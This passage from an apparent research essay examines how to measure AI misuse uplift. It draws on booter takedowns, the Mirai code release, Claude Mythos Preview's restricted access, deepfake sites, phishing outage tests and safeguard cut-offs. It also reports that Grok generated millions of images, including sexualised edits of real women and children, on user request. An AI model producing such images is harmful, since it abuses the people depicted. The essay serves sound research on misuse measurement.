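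Counts of major intrusions have both problems. The UK's NCSC recorded 204 "nationally significant" incidents in the year to August 2025, up from 89 the year before, according to CIR Magazine's *UK hit by four 'highly significant' cyber attacks a week*. Constantin gives 80 for the following year. The variance of these three counts is about 38 times their average, so they are far less predictable than counts of independent events would be. One criminal group or one widely used faulty program can cause many incidents at once, and the counts also depend on what the agency considers significant. With this much variation, detecting a doubling would take roughly 9 × 38, or about 340, expected incidents a year. Three years are too few to estimate the variation precisely, but a rise from 89 to 204 followed by a fall to 80 is a good reason not to attribute either change to AI.

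The most serious category has even fewer incidents. Advania's *NCSC annual review 2025*, a post on an IT company's community site, lists 1, 4, 12 and 18 "highly significant" incidents in the UK over four years. ChatGPT launched between the first count and the second. One year with one incident is not enough to establish the average rate. If the true average was 1 a year, the chance of 4 or more in the second year was only 2%. But if we assume only that the rate was the same in both years, there was a 19% chance that at least four of the five incidents would fall in the second.

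Studies with small counts also overestimate the effects they detect. With an expected count of 1, a result is significant only if there are at least 4 events. If AI had doubled the rate, a study would have about a 14% chance of reaching significance, and any significant estimate would be at least a fourfold rise.

### What a null result can rule out

A study that finds no change can still put an upper bound on the effect. If the expected number of events is 3, the chance of seeing none is e⁻³, or about 5%. Seeing none therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, an expected number above about 3 for the period studied.

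The same reasoning works for larger counts. The table assumes a known baseline and independent events, so real studies will do worse.

| Events | Expected number | Rise a study would detect 80% of the time | Largest rise still possible if the count did not change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud complaints to the FBI in a year | 1,000,000 | 0.25% | 0.2% |
| Nationally significant UK incidents in a year | 89 | 28% | 19% |
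| Highly significant UK incidents in a year | 12 | 85% | 62% |
| Mass-casualty attacks in England and Wales in ten years | 1 | Fivefold | Almost fivefold |

These bounds apply to the total number of events. The bound on uplift to the people who used AI is much wider. With 650 expected events and 650 observed, the total could have risen by at most 6.7%. If a tenth of offenders used the tool and had previously committed a tenth of the crime, each could still have become 67% more productive. If better defences had also stopped a fifth of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, the total without those improvements could have been up to 33% higher than the baseline (1.067/0.8), and each user could have become more than four times as productive.

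For mass-casualty attacks, the bound is too wide to be reassuring. The notes to ONS's homicide chart, which starts in April 2002, list two such attacks before ChatGPT's launch: the London bombings of July 2005, which killed 52 people, and the Manchester Arena bombing of May 2017, which killed 22. That is about one every ten years. Detecting a doubling would require a period long enough to expect 9 attacks at that rate, which is more than 90 years.

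The chart's notes list no attack on that scale between ChatGPT's launch and June 2026. At the old rate, the expected number of attacks in those three and a half years was about 0.35. Dividing the upper limit of 3 by 0.35 gives a bound of nearly nine times the old rate, so the absence of attacks is compatible with a rise from one a decade to almost one a year. The old rate is also uncertain because it rests on only two events. Pooling data from many countries would narrow the bound, but attacks that kill dozens are rare almost everywhere outside war zones, and a method that has never worked before has no baseline rate to multiply.

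## Designs that could measure misuse uplift

Phishing, image abuse and attacks on websites are common enough to study with natural experiments, but rare catastrophes are not. A credible design has four requirements. Offenders' access to the tool must actually change, by an amount researchers can measure. Researchers must be able to tell from the records which offences the change could have affected. The count must come from sensors or a fixed sample, so that publicity cannot inflate it. There must be enough offences to distinguish a realistic effect from ordinary variation.

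Studies of older criminal tools have come closer to meeting these requirements than the existing studies of AI.

### Websites that sell attacks

A denial-of-service attack floods a website or home connection with traffic until it stops working. Booters are websites that sell these attacks, typically for $10 to $20 a month, to customers who often lack the skill to launch one themselves. Police have closed many booters on known dates, and *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) measured how much attacks fell afterwards.

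The attack counts come from honeypots, decoy machines that attackers use without realising it, which record attacks whether or not victims report them. The main analysis is an interrupted time series of weekly counts from June 2016 to April 2019. It includes a growth trend and adjusts for the month and for Easter, because attacks rise in school holidays. The FBI's operation in December 2018 was associated with a fall of about 32% in weekly attacks (a coefficient of −0.393 on a logarithmic scale).

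| Event | Change in weekly attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking forum closes its booter market, October 2016 | −30% | 13 weeks |
| Sentencing over the vDOS booter, December 2017 | −24% | 3 weeks |
| Takedown of Webstresser, the largest booter, April 2018 | −21% | 3 weeks |
| Sentencing of an author of the Mirai malware, October 2018 | −40% | 8 weeks |
| FBI seizes 15 web addresses and arrests three operators, December 2018 | −32% | 10 weeks |

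Collier and colleagues first looked for periods when attacks fell well below the trend and then matched them with events, which makes the results look more certain than they are. But the timeline contains only 12 dated events in about 150 weeks. A randomly timed drop would have had just under a one-in-four chance of starting within three weeks after an event, so five matches are unlikely to be a coincidence.

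The study also compares the UK with the US. From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency paid Google to show warnings to people in the UK who searched for booters. On an index of attacks, the UK's slope fell from 3.2 in 2017 to −0.1 during the campaign, while the US slope rose from 5.3 to 6.8. The difference-in-differences is (−0.1 − 3.2) − (6.8 − 5.3) = −4.8. Booter customers often attack opponents in online games, usually in their own part of the world, so attacks on UK victims are a reasonable proxy for attacks by UK customers. However, a British court sentenced the vDOS offender within days of the campaign's start, which may explain some of the change.

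Booters also publish running totals of their attacks, and these fell at the same times as the honeypot counts. From March 2019, the booters' totals kept growing while the honeypot count flattened, probably because customers had moved to a kind of attack that the honeypots could not detect. A detector of AI-written phishing would have the same weakness, since it would show a fall in crime whenever criminals changed their writing tools.

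*DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) studied the December 2018 takedown using traffic from a major internet exchange and two internet providers, and also found only a temporary reduction.

A later takedown let researchers measure access. In December 2022 the FBI seized 49 web addresses belonging to the 48 largest booters, about half of those then operating. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Aftermath*, hosted the warning page to which police redirected visitors, which let them log who was still trying to reach the seized sites. More than half of the sites returned under new addresses, typically within a day, but the new addresses attracted 80% to 90% fewer visitors. Worldwide attacks fell by 20% to 40%, for about six weeks at most. A researcher who knew only how quickly the sites returned would have expected almost no effect.

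A second wave of seizures in May 2023 had little effect on attacks. *Taking Down Booters*, a post by Cambridge security researchers on the blog Light Blue Touchpaper, reports that the two major booters survived both waves. Customers who switched to them would make the fall in attacks smaller than the uplift that booters provide. Fear of arrest would make the fall larger, because it can stop people who still have access from attacking.

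### The release of Mirai's source code

Mirai was malware that took over home cameras, video recorders and routers and used them for denial-of-service attacks. Its author published the source code on 30 September 2016, which gave other people a working tool, much as publishing a model's weights does.

Devices infected with Mirai were unusually easy to identify because their traffic had a distinctive pattern. For *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, Antonakakis, April and colleagues monitored 4.7 million internet addresses for seven months. They expected about 86 packets of data to match the pattern by chance and recorded 116.2 billion. AI-written phishing emails carry no comparably clear mark of the model that wrote them.

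Even so, the effect of the release is hard to measure. SecurityWeek reported that infections rose considerably in the following weeks. Antonakakis and colleagues found 200,000 to 300,000 infected devices in September, a peak of 600,000 in late November and about 100,000 by the end of February. The peak came after someone adapted the malware to infect another type of router. The release probably made that adaptation possible, but the date of the peak depended on when someone found the new weakness.

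The number of infected devices is a poor measure of how many people gained a new ability. Mirai removed rival malware from the devices it infected, so its operators were competing for the same machines. The number of separate operators is a better measure. Antonakakis and colleagues found 33 groups of control servers with no shared infrastructure, although they could not prove that a different person ran each group.

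Counting attacks would be better still, but the record of attack commands begins on 27 September, only three days before the release. The forum that hosted the code also closed its booter market on 28 October, soon after the release. Mirai's author apparently published the code for fear of arrest, so the timing was not independent of police activity. AI companies know their release dates in advance, so they could arrange for researchers to start recording months earlier.

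### Claude Mythos Preview and the defenders' head start

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes how Anthropic limited access to a few major technology companies, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws in their software. This gave defenders a nine-week head start before 9 June, when Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

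Tests show a real jump in Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement in multi-step simulated attacks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined the results of about fifteen sets of tests and put the model about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting known flaws, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months.

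Epoch AI also counted serious flaws recorded at 21 organisations. The total was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. The companies had a better model, Mythos Preview, but they were also searching harder because Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for using it. If they searched three times as hard and found flaws in proportion, the better model would account for only a further 21% in May (3.62/3 = 1.21). Older models may also have been able to find many of the same flaws. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked piece of software whose maintainers had already used other AI scanners.

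The release fails most of the four requirements as an experiment on attackers. Attackers had no authorised access in April. Their access changed by an unknown amount in June, because of the safeguards and because they could already use OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which Epoch AI puts about three months ahead of the trend. Investigators can rarely tell from an intrusion which model the attacker used. Many flaws are recorded, but their number reflects how hard defenders are looking and can rise while harm falls.

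The release would work better as an experiment on defenders. Researchers could compare companies in the programme with similar ones outside it by counting the flaws that attackers exploited before each company fixed them. However, Anthropic chose the participants for their importance, so they differ from other companies, and fixes to shared software also protect companies outside the programme. If a future programme has more suitable applicants than places, choosing participants by lottery would remove the selection problem without helping attackers.

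### Grok's image editing

xAI's chatbot Grok posts images publicly on the social network X from a single account. Researchers can therefore count abusive images directly and know which tool made them, which is impossible for most fraud. xAI introduced image editing in December 2025, and users were soon asking Grok to undress women and children in photographs.

Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, found that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before 31 December and more than 4.4 million in the next nine. The surge began when Elon Musk, who owns X, shared a picture of himself in a bikini. People could already use the tool, so the fourteenfold rise came mostly from publicity rather than a change in access. Publicity can also make victims report more crimes, but here it increased use of the tool, so the date when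 people gained access is a poor guide to when they used it.

X limited image creation to paying users on 8 January. On 14 January it announced restrictions to stop Grok from undressing real people (Kapoor, 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*).

The best before-and-after figures come from AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026). About half of the sampled images showed people in minimal attire between 25 December and 1 January, but fewer than 10% did on 13–14 January. The share of such images therefore fell by about 80%, and their number must have fallen by more, because the total number of images also fell. If the total had halved, for example, the number of such images would have fallen by about 90%.

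Most of this drop seems to have come before the 14 January restrictions could have had much effect. The limit to paying users is a likely cause, along with any unannounced safeguards X had already added. Some of the surge might have faded without any restriction.

Later figures are not directly comparable. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, studied 50,041 conversations from 19 February to 27 March in which Grok produced an image. In about 3% of them, a user had asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok had produced one. Their definition differs from AI Forensics', and they have no data from before the restrictions. The choice of definition can change the estimate a lot. For the first days of January, Conger and colleagues put the share of sexualised images at 41% or more, while the Center for Countering Digital Hate, using a broader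 definition and nearly the same period, put it at 65%.

The larger gap in the evidence is the lack of data on what people did instead. X's restrictions did not cover Grok's own app and website, where users could make more explicit images in private. Some users may also have moved to other sites. Bloomberg's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reported that Grok was posting about 6,700 sexualised images an hour in early January, while TechSpot put the other top sites at 79 an hour combined. If the restrictions removed 90% of Grok's images and 5% of those reappeared on the other sites, those sites' output would rise from 79 to about 380 an hour. An increase that large would be easy to detect, so continued counts of images on those sites could have confirmed it or ruled it out.

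Three countries also blocked Grok. Indonesia announced its block on 10 January, and Malaysia soon followed (Fortune, 2026). The Philippines announced one on 15 January (RSIS, a Singapore research institute, 2026). ContentAsia's *Malaysia, Philippines, Indonesia lift Grok block* (2026) says all three had restored access by 26 January, but The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia lets Grok resume, lifting ban over sexualised images* (2026) dates Indonesia's decision to 1 February.

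These blocks are much weaker experiments than X's own restrictions because they began just as abuse was falling everywhere. If it had already fallen by 90%, even a perfect block could remove only the remaining 10%. Researchers would also need counts by the requester's country, but the counts by Conger and colleagues and AI Forensics combine all countries.

### Deepfakes after a law and a shutdown

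Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, looked for movement between sites. On 28 April 2025 the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which bans publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones. A week later MrDeepfakes, a major site for such images, shut down.

The researchers studied three other sites. For each section devoted to deepfakes, they built a synthetic control from other pornographic sections of the same site. Over the next 23 weeks, one site's deepfake section received 737 more posts a week than its control. A 4chan board where people mostly request such images received 3,294 more. To test significance, they repeated the analysis on each comparison section as if it were the affected one. The first site's deepfake section diverged from its control more than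 any of the 26 comparison sections did, which gives a p-value of 1/27, or 0.037.

The paper attributes the increases to displacement from MrDeepfakes, but its own figures cast doubt on whether displacement explains all of the increases. MrDeepfakes had 48,734 posts over about seven years, or roughly 134 a week, so its users would have had to become far more active after they moved. The first site's rise also began in March, before the House vote, and 4chan had been offline for much of April. Better image generators would increase deepfakes without increasing ordinary pornography, so the comparison sections cannot rule them out as a cause.

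Neither event took away anyone's AI tools, so the study does not measure misuse uplift. The same method would come much closer to measuring it if researchers applied it to the date when a widely used image generator added safeguards or closed.

### An outage test for phishing

An outage makes the tool unavailable without a new law or arrest to frighten people who still have access. Suppose that criminals draft 20% of phishing messages with one hosted model, and that an outage stops half of those. The total volume of phishing messages would then fall by 10%.

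A large email provider's records could reveal a dip lasting a few hours, which victims' reports could not, because people report fraud days or weeks later. The provider would need to store the arrival time of each message and run one unchanged detector over the whole period, so that updates to its filters did not alter the count. Automated password guessing, which does not need a chatbot, could serve as a comparison. If it fell at the same time, the cause would probably be a wider network failure.

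Criminals may also write messages days before sending them, which would hide the dip. Researchers could instead look at wordings that appear for the first time, or at replies in romance scams, where the fraudster has to answer a particular person fairly quickly.

The study would need many outages, because phishing arrives in large campaigns that make hourly counts uneven. If the count for a given hour typically varies by 25% from week to week, detecting a 10% dip with 80% power would take about 39 outages, even with a well-measured baseline. Chu and colleagues counted 28 major ChatGPT outages in 19 months. At that rate, the study would need more than two years of data from a single model, and longer if many of the outages were short.

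If the dip appeared, it would imply that the model's users sent twice as many messages with it as without it. As with other outages, this estimate would reflect the effect of suddenly losing the tool, and it would be too high if criminals just sent the missing messages later.

If phishing volume did not dip during an outage, the result would be harder to interpret. Suppose the data ruled out a fall of more than 2%. If an outage stops half of the phishing messages that depend on the model, criminals draft at most 4% of phishing with it. If most criminals switch to another model, so that only a tenth of those messages stop, the share could be as high as 20%. Criminals might also keep up their volume by sending worse messages, so the provider should measure how many recipients reply or click.

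### Records inside AI companies

AI companies could supply much of the missing information. Their usage logs show which accounts were producing fraudulent text before an outage, how many stopped and how many came back. Researchers who have only crime counts must guess at this first stage, the outage's effect on misuse of the AI.

Enforcement records provide further experiments, because banning an account cuts off one customer much as taking down a booter cuts off all of its customers. The company can often see whether the same person returns under another name, but not whether they move to a rival. It would be better to compare banned users with accounts that had behaved similarly but that the company detected only weeks later than with their own activity before the ban. Companies tend to catch people when they are unusually active, and some would have slowed down anyway.

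Data on individual accounts can also show how concentrated misuse is. Fontana and colleagues linked their 1,526 cases of abusive images to 839 users. The 170 users with more than one case accounted for 56% of the cases, and the nine most active for 20%, a concentration that the overall 3% rate does not show. Banning those nine could have prevented up to a fifth of the cases, if they had not returned.

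Safeguards could create an even better experiment. If a system scores each request for risk and refuses those above a cut-off, researchers could use a regression discontinuity, as in the study of GitHub's secret ranking, without the company weakening any safeguard. For example, they could compare how often web addresses mentioned in conversations just above and just below the cut-off later appeared on lists of phishing sites.

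That check would need data from outside the company, since its own records end when the user copies the text. A trusted third party could match the company's records with those of banks and email providers and publish only totals. It should also audit how the company selects cases, because companies have an interest in showing that their safeguards work and cannot study misuse they failed to detect.

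### Combining trials with field data

Controlled studies can estimate how much AI helps each user, but not how many criminals use it. AISI's fraud study, described earlier, is a step towards estimating the help each user gets. AISI ran more than 20,000 tests covering three kinds of offender, from people without technical skills to organised groups, and scored the answers using criteria it developed with law-enforcement experts. In 67.5% of cases, the model scored low on whether it gathered information better than a basic web search.

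However, the study scored the models' answers rather than people's performance, so it did not test uplift. It also covered only text, though a cloned voice or fake video may help a romance scammer more.

The dilution formula given earlier can combine the results of such a trial with those of the outage test. Suppose an outage reduces phishing by 4% and cuts off half of the model's users, according to the company's logs, and people in a trial produce 40% less without the model. Users of the model must then send 20% of all phishing messages (0.04/(0.5 × 0.4)). If all of them lost access, phishing would fall by 8% (0.2 × 0.4).

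The 8% figure is the 4% dip divided by the share of users who were cut off, one half, so it does not depend on the trial. If the volunteers in the trial were a poor substitute for criminals and the true loss was 20%, users would be sending 40% of the messages, but the total effect would still be 8%. The outage and the logs therefore estimate the model's total contribution to the volume of phishing, while the trial shows whether that contribution comes from many people who each gain a little or a few who gain a lot.

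An independent estimate of the share of messages that come from users of the model would help check all three. If the share were only 5%, each user would have to lose 160% of their output to produce the same dip. That is impossible, so at least one of the measurements would have to be wrong.
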